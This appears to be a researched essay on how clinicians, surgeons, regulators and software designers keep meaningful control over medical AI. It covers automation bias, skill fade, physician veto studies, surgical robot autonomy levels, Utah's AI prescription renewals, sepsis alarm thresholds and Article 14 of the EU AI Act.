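Sometimes the software agrees with a doctor's mistaken first opinion, so there is no disagreement to alert the doctor to the error. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that such "false confirmation" affects between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

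The evidence is more favourable for medical notes. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to consultations and writes them up, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers find omissions particularly hard to spot. A doctor can easily correct "left knee" to "right knee", but if the draft leaves out a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned in passing, the doctor has to remember it.

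### Skills that fade

Step 3 also assumes that clinicians keep the skills they need to check the software. A 2025 colonoscopy study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to help find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, casts doubt on this. Ong and colleagues report that the endoscopists' detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower when they then worked without the AI. They call this a potential dependency effect, and the caution is appropriate because a before-and-after difference can have other causes, such as a change in the patients. If the effect is real, it is serious, because missed adenomas raise the risk that cancer will develop before the next examination.

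Clinicians themselves worry about relying too much on AI. In *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies. In one, staff at an American hospital that used AI to detect sepsis named over-reliance and the resulting loss of skill as a barrier to its use.

Trainees may face a bigger problem, since they could fail to acquire the skills in the first place. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence, and requiring practising clinicians to handle a minimum number of cases without AI. These cases would also provide the baseline needed to tell whether a doctor's skills are declining.

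### Whether the doctor improves the result

A reviewer who catches some mistakes but wrongly changes a similar number of good answers adds nothing to accuracy. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors GPT-4 alongside conventional resources and others only the conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources.

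Doctors working with AI did better in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises one in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether its assessment came before or after the doctor's. However, doctors with AI did not automatically outperform AI alone in either trial.

Written cases favour the software, because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. They also give little information about the values at stake in the chemotherapy decision. But GPT-4 is an old model, and as the software gets better at diagnosis, a doctor's veto becomes harder to defend on accuracy alone.

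*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of a physician veto over g-AMIE, a version of the company's diagnostic chatbot that may interview patients but not advise them. A second AI agent screens each message for individual medical advice. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads everything on one screen, can edit the note and the message, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. No diagnosis or treatment plan is supposed to reach the patient before this review.

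Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians were under the same ban on giving advice as g-AMIE. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing whether a human or an AI had conducted the interview, and 19 other physicians rated the results. g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, based on an automated comparison with the scenarios' true diagnoses.

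The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. Yet their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Their edits improved the diagnosis more often, in about 12 scenarios, when the early-career physicians had conducted the interview. The raters approved of the reviewer's overall decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and they usually objected that the reviewer had not edited the notes appropriately.

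Vedadi and colleagues give several reasons for caution in interpreting this. Reviewers and raters may have had different purposes, such as billing or explaining things to the patient, and the usual standards for judging notes may not suit AI-written ones. Reviewers did consistently correct details the software had made up. In interviews, they also complained that the system gave them too little opportunity to contact the patient or escalate care, so they had less control than a doctor would normally expect.

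g-AMIE's reviewers had a real veto at the right time, which is much more than a doctor has who looks at prescription renewals after they have gone to the pharmacy. But on the evidence of this study, using the veto did not make the diagnoses better. A hospital that wants doctors to have the last word may still have good reasons, such as respect for patients' values or the need for someone to answer for the decision. It should not assume that diagnostic accuracy is one of them.

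### Time to check

Reviewing an AI's work before approving it can take clinicians considerable time. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time a physician had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study, partly because the AI's notes were long. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor reviews 200 AI-drafted replies to patients a day and spends 30 seconds on each, which takes 100 minutes. If 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, four are wrong each day. A doctor who catches 70% of these errors would still send 1.2 wrong messages a day on average, or 300 over 250 working days. Spending a full minute on each draft might catch more errors but would take over three hours a day.

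A doctor who has to check 200 software-written drafts a day can stop any message but doesn't control how many errors get through. That number depends mostly on whoever assigned one person that many drafts, and on how often the software is wrong.

Time pressure can also make mistakes worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

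When ignoring a draft takes no effort, clinicians often do so. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which created unnecessary reading. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* similarly found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts, and that the time savings were inconsistent. These clinicians were clearly not approving everything unread. But they could ignore a draft and write their own reply, whereas a doctor whose software acts unless someone cancels has to do extra work to disagree.

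### The cost of disagreeing

Standing, the other half of step 4, requires more than permission to override. Once a hospital adopts a tool because studies show that it reduces errors, following its advice becomes normal, and a doctor who departs from it may have to justify the decision. Colleagues can defend a doctor who follows bad advice by saying that anyone would have done the same, but if a doctor rejects good advice and the patient suffers, there is a record that the tool was right. However a court would rule, a cautious doctor has a reason to follow the tool's advice even when in doubt.

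It is fair to place some burden on doctors to explain why they overrode a program. If a well-tested program flags a probable bleed on a brain scan, a doctor who sends the patient home should be able to say why. Omeljančiuk and colleagues' view of accurate tools implies this. But the burden should depend on the evidence for this type of patient, and a program that works well in adults may deserve little deference when the patient is a child. The burden makes no sense when the choice depends on what the patient wants. If a man would rather live with a bad knee than have an operation, neither he nor the doctor who respects his decision has deviated from anything.

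The way a hospital records decisions can add to the pressure. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, a tired doctor will tend to approve. The hospital can counter this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

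### Designing a better review

Defenders of clinician control can reply that most of these experiments tested poor designs. Researchers gave doctors plausible advice with no indication of when to doubt it. A better design might produce better review, and some evidence supports this.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence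 interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be quite small.

In this design, doctors use warnings from other machines to decide where to look. This makes good use of their limited attention but leaves them dependent on the warnings. If all three models miss the same error, the wrong answer gets a green light, and the experiment with CORA's citations suggests that doctors would be less likely to resist it.

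The form of an explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses by radiologists and more appropriate reliance on the AI. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. But in another randomised study, which *AI Consilium* cites, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations. This may be because a doctor can find a false step in a written argument, while a highlighted patch on a scan shows only which area the software relied on.

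A third approach uses software to screen cases and clinicians to confirm them. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested this on text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. No tool or combination of tools was accurate enough to sort the messages without a clinician. Sending a clinician every message that at least two tools had flagged caught 93.9% of the hazards and missed five per 1,000 messages. This saved clinicians little time, because they still had to look at 878 of every 1,000 messages. A less sensitive screen reduced the number to 729 but missed 12 hazards per 1,000 messages.

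Training alone looks less promising. The 44 physicians in Pakistan still followed bad AI advice after 20 hours of training, though they might have done worse without it. Ong and colleagues suggest adding simulations in which the AI fails, and "surprise breaks" when clinicians have to work without it.

Hospitals also need to find out whether their reviewers are catching errors. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a low rate of edits may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them properly. Disagreement between a human and an AI does not show which one is wrong, either. In one study the paper cites, both extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies. Similarly, doctors agreed with 91% of Doctronic's renewal recommendations, but that figure does not show who was right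 in the other 9% or how many of the agreed renewals were mistakes. A hospital could learn more by putting drafts with known errors into a test queue and counting how many its doctors catch at their normal working speed.

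## How the clinician's part changes as machines act more independently

A doctor can check a message drafted by AI and decide whether to send it, but a surgeon who supervises a robot has to judge its work while it is cutting or sewing. Some programs now act without any clinician looking at the case.

### What surgeons must do at each level

Ficuciello and colleagues work out the surgeon's duties from a six-level scale of autonomy that Guang-Zhong Yang and others proposed for medical robots in 2017.

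| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduces the surgeon's movements | Performs the whole operation through the robot |
| 1 | Corrects or restricts the surgeon's movements | Operates, and overrides corrections that are wrong |
| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon has chosen | Watches, hands off the controls, and steps in if necessary |
| 3 | Works out strategies for a task | Chooses or approves a strategy, then supervises |
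| 4 | Performs an entire operation | Supervises |
| 5 | Performs an entire operation | Nothing |

At level 0, the surgeon has control by design. The robot scales down hand movements and filters out tremor, but only to make the instruments move more closely to how the surgeon intends. Surgeons normally use the da Vinci system this way. There were about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

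At level 1, the robot may resist the surgeon's movements. Engineers can program "virtual fixtures", which are invisible boundaries or paths inside the body. If an instrument approaches a forbidden region, such as the area around an artery, the controls become stiffer. But the surgeon may have a good reason to go there, for example because a tumour has grown around the artery. Surgeons therefore need a way to override the resistance, and enough time and information to decide whether to use it. Surgeons who drew the boundary know why it is there. If the robot drew it, using what it learned from earlier operations, the boundary may be wrong and the surgeon has to check it more often.

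At level 2, the surgeon picks a task and lets the robot do it. They check on it at intervals instead of guiding each movement, and intervene if something goes wrong. How often they need to check depends heavily on what the robot is working on.

At level 3, the surgeon also has to judge the robot's plan. CyberKnife, a robot that treats tumours with precisely aimed radiation, generates a treatment plan that a clinician must review and approve. To review it properly, clinicians have to understand why the robot proposes it, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time, while resisting automation bias. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need to explain their strategies. They expect plans to become harder to judge if robots stop learning from human-made plans and start learning from the results of their own, because surgeons may then find the reasoning unfamiliar.

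### Bone and soft tissue

ROBODOC and STAR can both work at level 2, but they make very different demands on the surgeon. ROBODOC mills a cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip, following a plan based on a CT scan. Bone is rigid, so the robot can measure it precisely and predict how it will change during milling. In a study of 78 hip replacements, no patient in the robot group fractured a thigh bone during surgery, and X-rays showed that their implants fitted better than implants in bones that surgeons had shaped by hand. The supervising surgeon mainly has to check that the robot follows the plan.

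STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, sews two ends of intestine together. Intestine moves with breathing and blood flow and changes shape when a needle pulls on it. STAR therefore tracks fluorescent markers in the tissue with a special camera, limits thread tension with a force sensor, and adjusts its stitching plan as the tissue moves. In tests on an anaesthetised pig, it outperformed expert surgeons on several measures of the finished join.

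STAR's supervisor has to watch the tissue as well as the robot, and judge whether the robot is adapting correctly to unexpected changes. If a hospital required the same supervision for every level 2 robot, surgeons would either watch STAR too little or watch ROBODOC more than necessary.

### Where surgical robots stand now

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 42 at autonomy level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The three most autonomous robots mill bone for knee and hip implants, take prostate biopsies, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data, including all three at level 3.

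Experts apply the scale differently, so these numbers are less certain than they look. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, at level 3 because it also plans the operation for the individual patient. Ficuciello and colleagues put ROBODOC at level 2 for much the same work. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, call bone milling a level 4 action because the machine, rather than the surgeon's hand, removes the bone. Experts also disagree about the bottom of the scale. Attanasio, Scaglioni and De Momi (2021), in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, place most commercial robots at level 0, while Lee and colleagues' version starts at level 1.

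The surgeon beside a bone-milling robot does the same job whether the robot is at autonomy level 2, 3 or 4. To learn who is in control, a hospital should therefore ask what the surgeon can see and stop, and how quickly, before asking about the robot's level.

The autonomy already used on patients in bone milling is also simple, because the robot carries out a programmed sequence. Robots that learn to operate from examples are still in the laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

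In the best-known experiment with a learning robot, which Kim, Krieger and colleagues described in *Science Robotics* in 2025, a system called SRT-H clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders from pigs without human help. It succeeded every time. One part of the system plans the next step and expresses it in words, such as an instruction to grip a duct or correct a poor grip, and another part turns the words into movements. But the experiment covered only one stage of gallbladder removal and used dead tissue, which does not bleed or move with breathing.

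In 2026, Yee and colleagues moved on to live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four rabbits, and trained a two-armed robot on the recordings. The robot then removed the appendix in three of four other rabbits. It could use its electric cutting instrument only if five conditions held, including one set by a safety lock that the operator controlled.

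The surgeon also told the robot when to move from one phase to the next, such as from lifting the appendix to cutting it. Yee and colleagues had built software to do this, but it failed with the camera they used in the live operations, so they do not claim full autonomy. The surgeon made this decision because the software had failed, and a better version could take it over without anyone asking whether a human ought to make it.

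In simulator tests, the versions of the robot that most closely predicted the surgeon's recorded movements tended to be less safe when they operated on their own. Close imitation of a good surgeon is therefore poor evidence of safety for anyone deciding whether to approve such a robot.

### When a veto could cost the patient

Ficuciello and colleagues generally want surgeons to stay in control, but they ask whether this is always good for the patient. If a robot can plan and act faster than a human, it might be better to let it start by default and give the surgeon a short time to stop it. Even that might be too slow in some emergencies. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a bulge in a weakened artery. A robot working inside the blood vessel might stabilise the patient sooner if it did not have to wait for permission.

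A 2019 proposal places "restricted unconditional autonomy" between autonomy levels 3 and 4. The robot would choose a strategy and carry it out with no human veto, but only for a small part of an operation. No surgical robot worked this way at the time.

Whether a veto helps depends on how many of the robot's mistakes it would prevent and how much harm the delay would do. Suppose a robot makes a fatal choice in 2 of every 100 emergencies, and a surgeon with a veto would stop half of these. The veto would save one patient, but if three others died because of the wait, patients as a group would be better off without it. If the robot made a fatal choice in 10 of every 100 emergencies, the same veto would save five patients, more than the three lost to the delay.

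Nobody has these figures for a robot that treats aneurysms. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest comparing robots with human surgeons before granting such autonomy. They also note that robots may one day perform procedures that no human can, which would make this comparison impossible.

Medicine already accepts similar autonomy outside surgery. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock without anyone having to approve it. Gumbs and colleagues count defibrillators and pacemakers as level 5 "in all but name" because they sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved. A defibrillator does only one narrow job, though, and in that respect it is closer to restricted unconditional autonomy. A cardiologist still has some control over it, by setting the heart rate at which it will act and reading its records afterwards.

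The comparison makes the proposal less strange but does not justify it. A defibrillator has to recognise a few rhythms and choose among a few responses. A robot would have to find its way through a damaged artery that may look different in every patient, and it could go wrong in many more ways.

### The surgeon who needs the robot most

Control and benefit can also conflict when there is no emergency. Microsurgeons reconnect tiny vessels and nerves, for example to reattach a severed finger, and work at the limits of what a human hand can do. Microsurgeons are scarce, and diabetes and ageing populations are increasing the number of patients who could benefit from these operations. A robot that sewed vessels by itself would let less experienced surgeons offer them.

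Small vessels are slippery and hard to predict, so it may take a very experienced microsurgeon to notice that a robot's stitch is going wrong. The surgeons who gain most from the robot would then be the least able to supervise it. In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) ask whether special training could solve this, but leave the question open. They still see microsurgery and emergency surgery as the main sources of tension between control and the patient's benefit.

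The mammogram experiment gives some reason for concern, since inexperienced radiologists were much worse than very experienced ones at rejecting wrong suggestions. With most of today's robots, a surgeon who doesn't like what the machine is doing can stop it and finish by hand. But in microsurgery, a less expert surgeon could stop a robot halfway round a one-millimetre artery and might then be unable to complete the join, so stopping it would prevent further damage but not save the operation.

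A hospital could have an expert supervise remotely, but it would still need the kind of expert whose scarcity led it to buy the robot. It could also argue that a less well supervised operation is better than none. That argument is strong if the patient would otherwise lose a finger, but much weaker if an experienced microsurgeon works an hour away.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a general practice photograph the patient's eyes. If the pictures are good enough, the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. No specialist has to look at the pictures first.

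Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. It detected about 87% of those who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared about 91% of those who did not. The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

At that rate, 13 of every 100 people with the disease would get an all-clear. This may still be much better than no screening, because many people with diabetes do not see an eye specialist every year. The practice's own doctor can refer anyone, but usually has no training in reading retinal photographs and no way to tell which all-clears are wrong. The people who chose the program's threshold, and the regulator who accepted its error rate, have more influence than the doctor over who sees a specialist.

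### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's chatbot goes further than a screening test because its decision can lead to a patient receiving a drug. It renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Besides the exclusions in Doctronic's agreement with the state, the chatbot has technical blocks against dispensing controlled substances. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists can see when a renewal came from AI and may refer any such renewal to one of the company's physicians.

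Fierce Healthcare reports that when one of the company's doctors did not approve a renewal the software had recommended, that doctor asked for more information. A second doctor then reviewed the case and usually thought the request unnecessary. Counting every renewal that either doctor considered appropriate raises agreement with the software from 91% to 97%. But the second doctor saw only cases the first had not approved, so this review could raise the figure but not lower it.

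Doctors thought the software had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them instead of recommending renewal. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would spare some patients a wait, but it would probably also let through some renewals that a doctor would have stopped.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed cases where its doctors and its software disagreed and found that the risk to the patient was never more than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

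The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, adds that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is sensible because doctors often disagree. But if the chatbot never asks about a symptom, neither reviewer will know the patient has it.

Seven months after AI prescribing launched in Utah, doctors were still authorising every renewal, although Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". There are therefore no results yet on what happens when doctors stop checking renewals first.

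Accounts of the next phase also differ. Healthesystems and *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describe a retrospective review of the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample.

Utah has meanwhile approved other systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Legion, Nolla and August AI had pilots there by October 2026. Legion's software renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. It must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a human.

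Nolla's app can issue an initial prescription for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that patients fill in a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and receive a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. Two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, a physician reviews every case after the prescription is issued, at least once a week. After that, a physician reviews a monthly sample of 10% of cases, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human.

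Utah's first agreement ruled out new prescriptions, but within ten months the state had authorised another company to issue them. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, had warned about this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She said that people approve one use of AI and soon find they have let in much more of it than they planned.

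### Control by setting the rules

Once doctors stop approving each prescription, control moves to the people who set the rules and monitor the results. There is good evidence for this in Utah, where Perrone reports that several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, came off Doctronic's list after doctors raised safety concerns. Taking a dangerous drug off the list protects everyone who might have asked for it, not just the one patient whose renewal a doctor is reviewing.

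The people who write the rules decide when doctors may stop checking. Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state before it can move to the next stage. For Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would miss both companies' agreement thresholds, while its 97% would meet only Nolla's. The thresholds need not be the same because the drugs are different, but how agreement is counted could decide whether a doctor sees the next patient's prescription.

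Monitoring has limits that no rule can remove. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Sampling can also miss rare mistakes. If a company renews 2,000 prescriptions in a month, two of them dangerous, and doctors check a random 10%, there is an 81% chance that they will see neither of the dangerous ones.

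The state also depends on Doctronic for the reviewing doctors and the monthly reports. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state was mostly accepting the company's word and should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The only publication about the technology at that time was a study by the company's scientists, which tested whether the software could diagnose patients, not whether it could safely renew their prescriptions. Utah has since started an independent evaluation and set up a working group with the medical board, which should better equip state officials to use their power.

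The rule-setters can therefore control the program, provided that they understand it, get reliable information and are willing to stop it, but they do not control each renewal. This may be good enough for acne cream, since a patient who gets a rash can usually stop using it before much harm is done. It is much harder to accept for a blood thinner, because a patient could bleed badly before the monthly sample reaches a doctor.

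A few people can still affect the individual case. The pharmacist can refer a renewal to a doctor, but may know only what other drugs the patient takes. The patient may have stomach pain that makes a blood thinner dangerous, but not know that it matters. Whether the patient mentions it then depends on the chatbot's questions, which Doctronic chooses.

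## Designers and producers

Doctronic's choice of questions affects every patient who asks its chatbot for a prescription renewal. Yet the papers reviewed by Hille and colleagues mostly describe designers as enablers, who build things for others to use, such as mechanisms for validating and certifying a program. That role covers only a small part of what designers decide. The few papers that put designers in control do not explain the designers' duties, beyond saying that nobody could manage the task alone.

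### Decisions that settle later cases

In the earlier sepsis example, someone at the company makes at least seven decisions about the warning program long before it first alerts hospital staff.

| Decision | Example | What it settles for later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults on general wards | Whether anyone has tested the program on people like them |
| Training data | Records from five large city hospitals | Whose symptoms the program recognises best |
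| Alarm threshold | A risk score of 60 out of 100 | Who gets an urgent visit from a doctor |
| Screen | A red number, with or without the readings behind it | What a doctor can check in thirty seconds |
| Override | A button that silences the alarm for one patient | Whether a nurse who knows better can act on it |
| Logging | The score, the time and the doctor's response | What an investigator can find out after a death |
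| Updates | A new version every three months | Whether the staff's experience of the program still holds |

A hospital can reverse few of these decisions. It can use the program in fewer wards than the producer intended and can sometimes delay an update. It usually cannot retrain the model, and it cannot recover data that the software did not record.

Some producers let the customer set the threshold, which gives the customer only part of the control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an imaginary hiring system in which software scores video interviews and the employer chooses the pass mark. Nobody explains to the employer how the software arrives at a score. The employer therefore controls how many candidates pass but not the scoring criteria. A hospital that picks its own sepsis threshold is in much the same position, because the producer still decides what counts as a sign of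 sepsis.

### Choosing a threshold

The following figures are invented to illustrate what a threshold does. Of 10,000 patients admitted to a group of hospitals, 500 have sepsis. The program's designer can choose between two settings.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who trigger an alarm | 400 | 300 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the program misses | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 950 | 380 |
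| All alarms | 1,350 | 680 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 44% |

Whoever chooses setting B over setting A decides, before any clinician is involved, that the program will miss 100 more patients in exchange for 670 fewer alarms. Doctors and nurses will notice some of the missed patients anyway, but under B they have twice as many to find without an alarm.

Setting A looks like the obvious choice. It catches 100 more patients with a life-threatening illness than setting B and produces 570 more false alarms, or 5.7 for each extra patient. If a nurse needs ten minutes to deal with each false alarm, the additional work comes to 95 hours.

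Staff who hear too many false alarms stop responding quickly. Suppose an alarm system correctly flags 400 patients under setting A and 300 under setting B, but A also raises more false alarms. If staff respond in time to 65% of the correct alarms under A and 90% under B, then 260 patients get prompt treatment under A and 270 under B. Setting B helps slightly more patients even though it misses more. A designer who doesn't know how staff respond to alarms cannot tell which setting is better. Even with perfect information, the choice involves a value judgement, because false alarms take nurses' time away from other patients.

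### Control over kinds of cases

The designer who sets the threshold meets most of the definition of an agent in control. How the program handles a patient with a score of 55 depends on how much weight the designer gave to missed cases. The designer can easily change the threshold and has weeks or months to study test results, while a doctor on a busy ward may have only seconds to think.

But the designer controls only how the system treats kinds of cases. They cannot name any of the 100 extra patients whom setting B misses, or make an exception for a patient whose history makes the score misleading. A traffic engineer has this sort of control over a pedestrian crossing. Pedestrians choose when to step off the kerb, but if the engineer sets the green light to last eight seconds, people who walk slowly will not get across in time.

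Designers make these decisions long before the patient falls ill, but producers of most hospital software keep some control after release because they can send every customer a warning or a new version. If a producer learns in March that its threshold is dangerous and leaves it unchanged until September, it cannot blame the harm to patients in August on its original design decision. Control is more doubtful for a programmer who has left the company, or for a device that nobody can alter once it is in use.

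Designers also cannot foresee every use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use the example of a hammer, which people can use as a weapon but should not. The user is responsible for using it properly, unless the hammer is clearly faulty. By that standard, if a hospital runs the adult sepsis program on its children's ward, where normal pulse rates are higher, the hospital is to blame for any resulting harm.

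The answer changes if the producer encouraged the misuse or could easily have predicted it. The same researchers describe a car that can complete a whole trip by itself under normal conditions, but that the driver must supervise constantly. Its manufacturer stresses the car's ability in its advertising, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by an inattentive driver. Likewise, a producer whose sales staff recommend the sepsis program for "every bed in the hospital" could not claim to be surprised when the children's ward uses it. The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants the FDA to make developers evaluate the potential uses of their systems when they apply for approval, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

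A more difficult problem, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out, is that even a system's programmer may find its decisions hard to explain or predict. This matters less than it seems for control over kinds of cases. A designer who cannot explain a single score can still know from testing that the program misses 100 patients in 500, just as a drug company can know how often a drug causes a rash without knowing why only some patients get it.

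Test results describe a model as it was when tested, so they can go out of date if it keeps learning after release. In response to an earlier FDA request for comments, the device lobby group MDMA argued that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may carry less risk and need no monitoring once on the market. It accepted that models that update themselves could call for special monitoring, MedTech Dive reports. The argument about locked models is weak because the hospital can change even if the program does not. If a laboratory replaces a blood test with a more sensitive one, for instance, the old threshold may then produce far more alarms.

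Generative AI, which produces text and other content, gives designers even less control. A chatbot that answers patients' questions has no single threshold to set. Its producer has also often built it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that may belong to another company. If that company changes the model, the chatbot may start giving different advice even though its producer has changed nothing. The producer can regain some control by contracting for a fixed version of the model and testing the next version before switching to it.

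### The engineer and the producer

Engineers can also object that they only did what the company told them, which is a good reason to separate their duties from the producer's. Ficuciello and colleagues, writing about surgical robots, list engineers, designers and producers separately among those who share the duties, and want each one's duties to fit their competence and role.

Engineers should find out where their program fails and tell the people who can do something about it, in words those people will understand. An ethics initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which Hille and colleagues quote, recommends that the people who create autonomous technologies understand the implications of their work. The initiative was writing about weapons, but its advice applies equally to a sepsis alarm.

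The producer's duties concern what it can decide. It chooses the intended use, pays for the tests, approves the threshold, writes the advertising and can withdraw the product, none of which a junior engineer can do.

Suppose an engineer discovers that the program often misses sepsis in patients whose medication slows the pulse. The engineer reports this in writing, with an estimate of how many patients it affects. Managers could fix the fault, exclude these patients from the intended use, warn hospitals or postpone the release. If they release the program without a warning, the engineer has done their duty and the producer is to blame. If the engineer instead keeps quiet because the deadline is close, they deserve some of the blame, and so does the company if it has taught its staff not to report bad news.

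If a manager asks the engineer to leave the finding out of the file for the regulator, following orders is a poor excuse for doing so. The engineer may be one of the few people who know the file is false and can therefore prevent the deception. It is less clear whether they must resign if the company overrules them in an honest disagreement about the threshold, because their replacement might know and care less about the program's faults.

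Dividing the duties this way can leave nobody who meets the tracing condition. In a large company, the engineer who understands the model may have no say over its release, while the executive who approves the release may have seen only a sales forecast. A producer can prevent this by naming someone who has read the test results and can stop the release.

### What regulators require of producers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing meaningful human control into law. It applies to high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that use AI and need approval from an outside body. The producer, which the Act calls the provider, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

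- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

These measures must address foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a producer could not ignore the children's ward. Other articles require automatic logging and instructions that include the system's accuracy.

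Article 14 mostly requires producers to make it possible for others to control the system. Producers must provide a stop button, for example, but other people decide when to use it. A sepsis program could satisfy Article 14 at either setting A or setting B, provided that doctors could see the score and ignore the alarm. The choice between the two settings falls under the Act's separate requirements on risk management and accuracy, which do not set a threshold either.

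None of this yet binds producers of medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in these products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it also proposed moving medical devices into a group of products to which these requirements would not apply directly.

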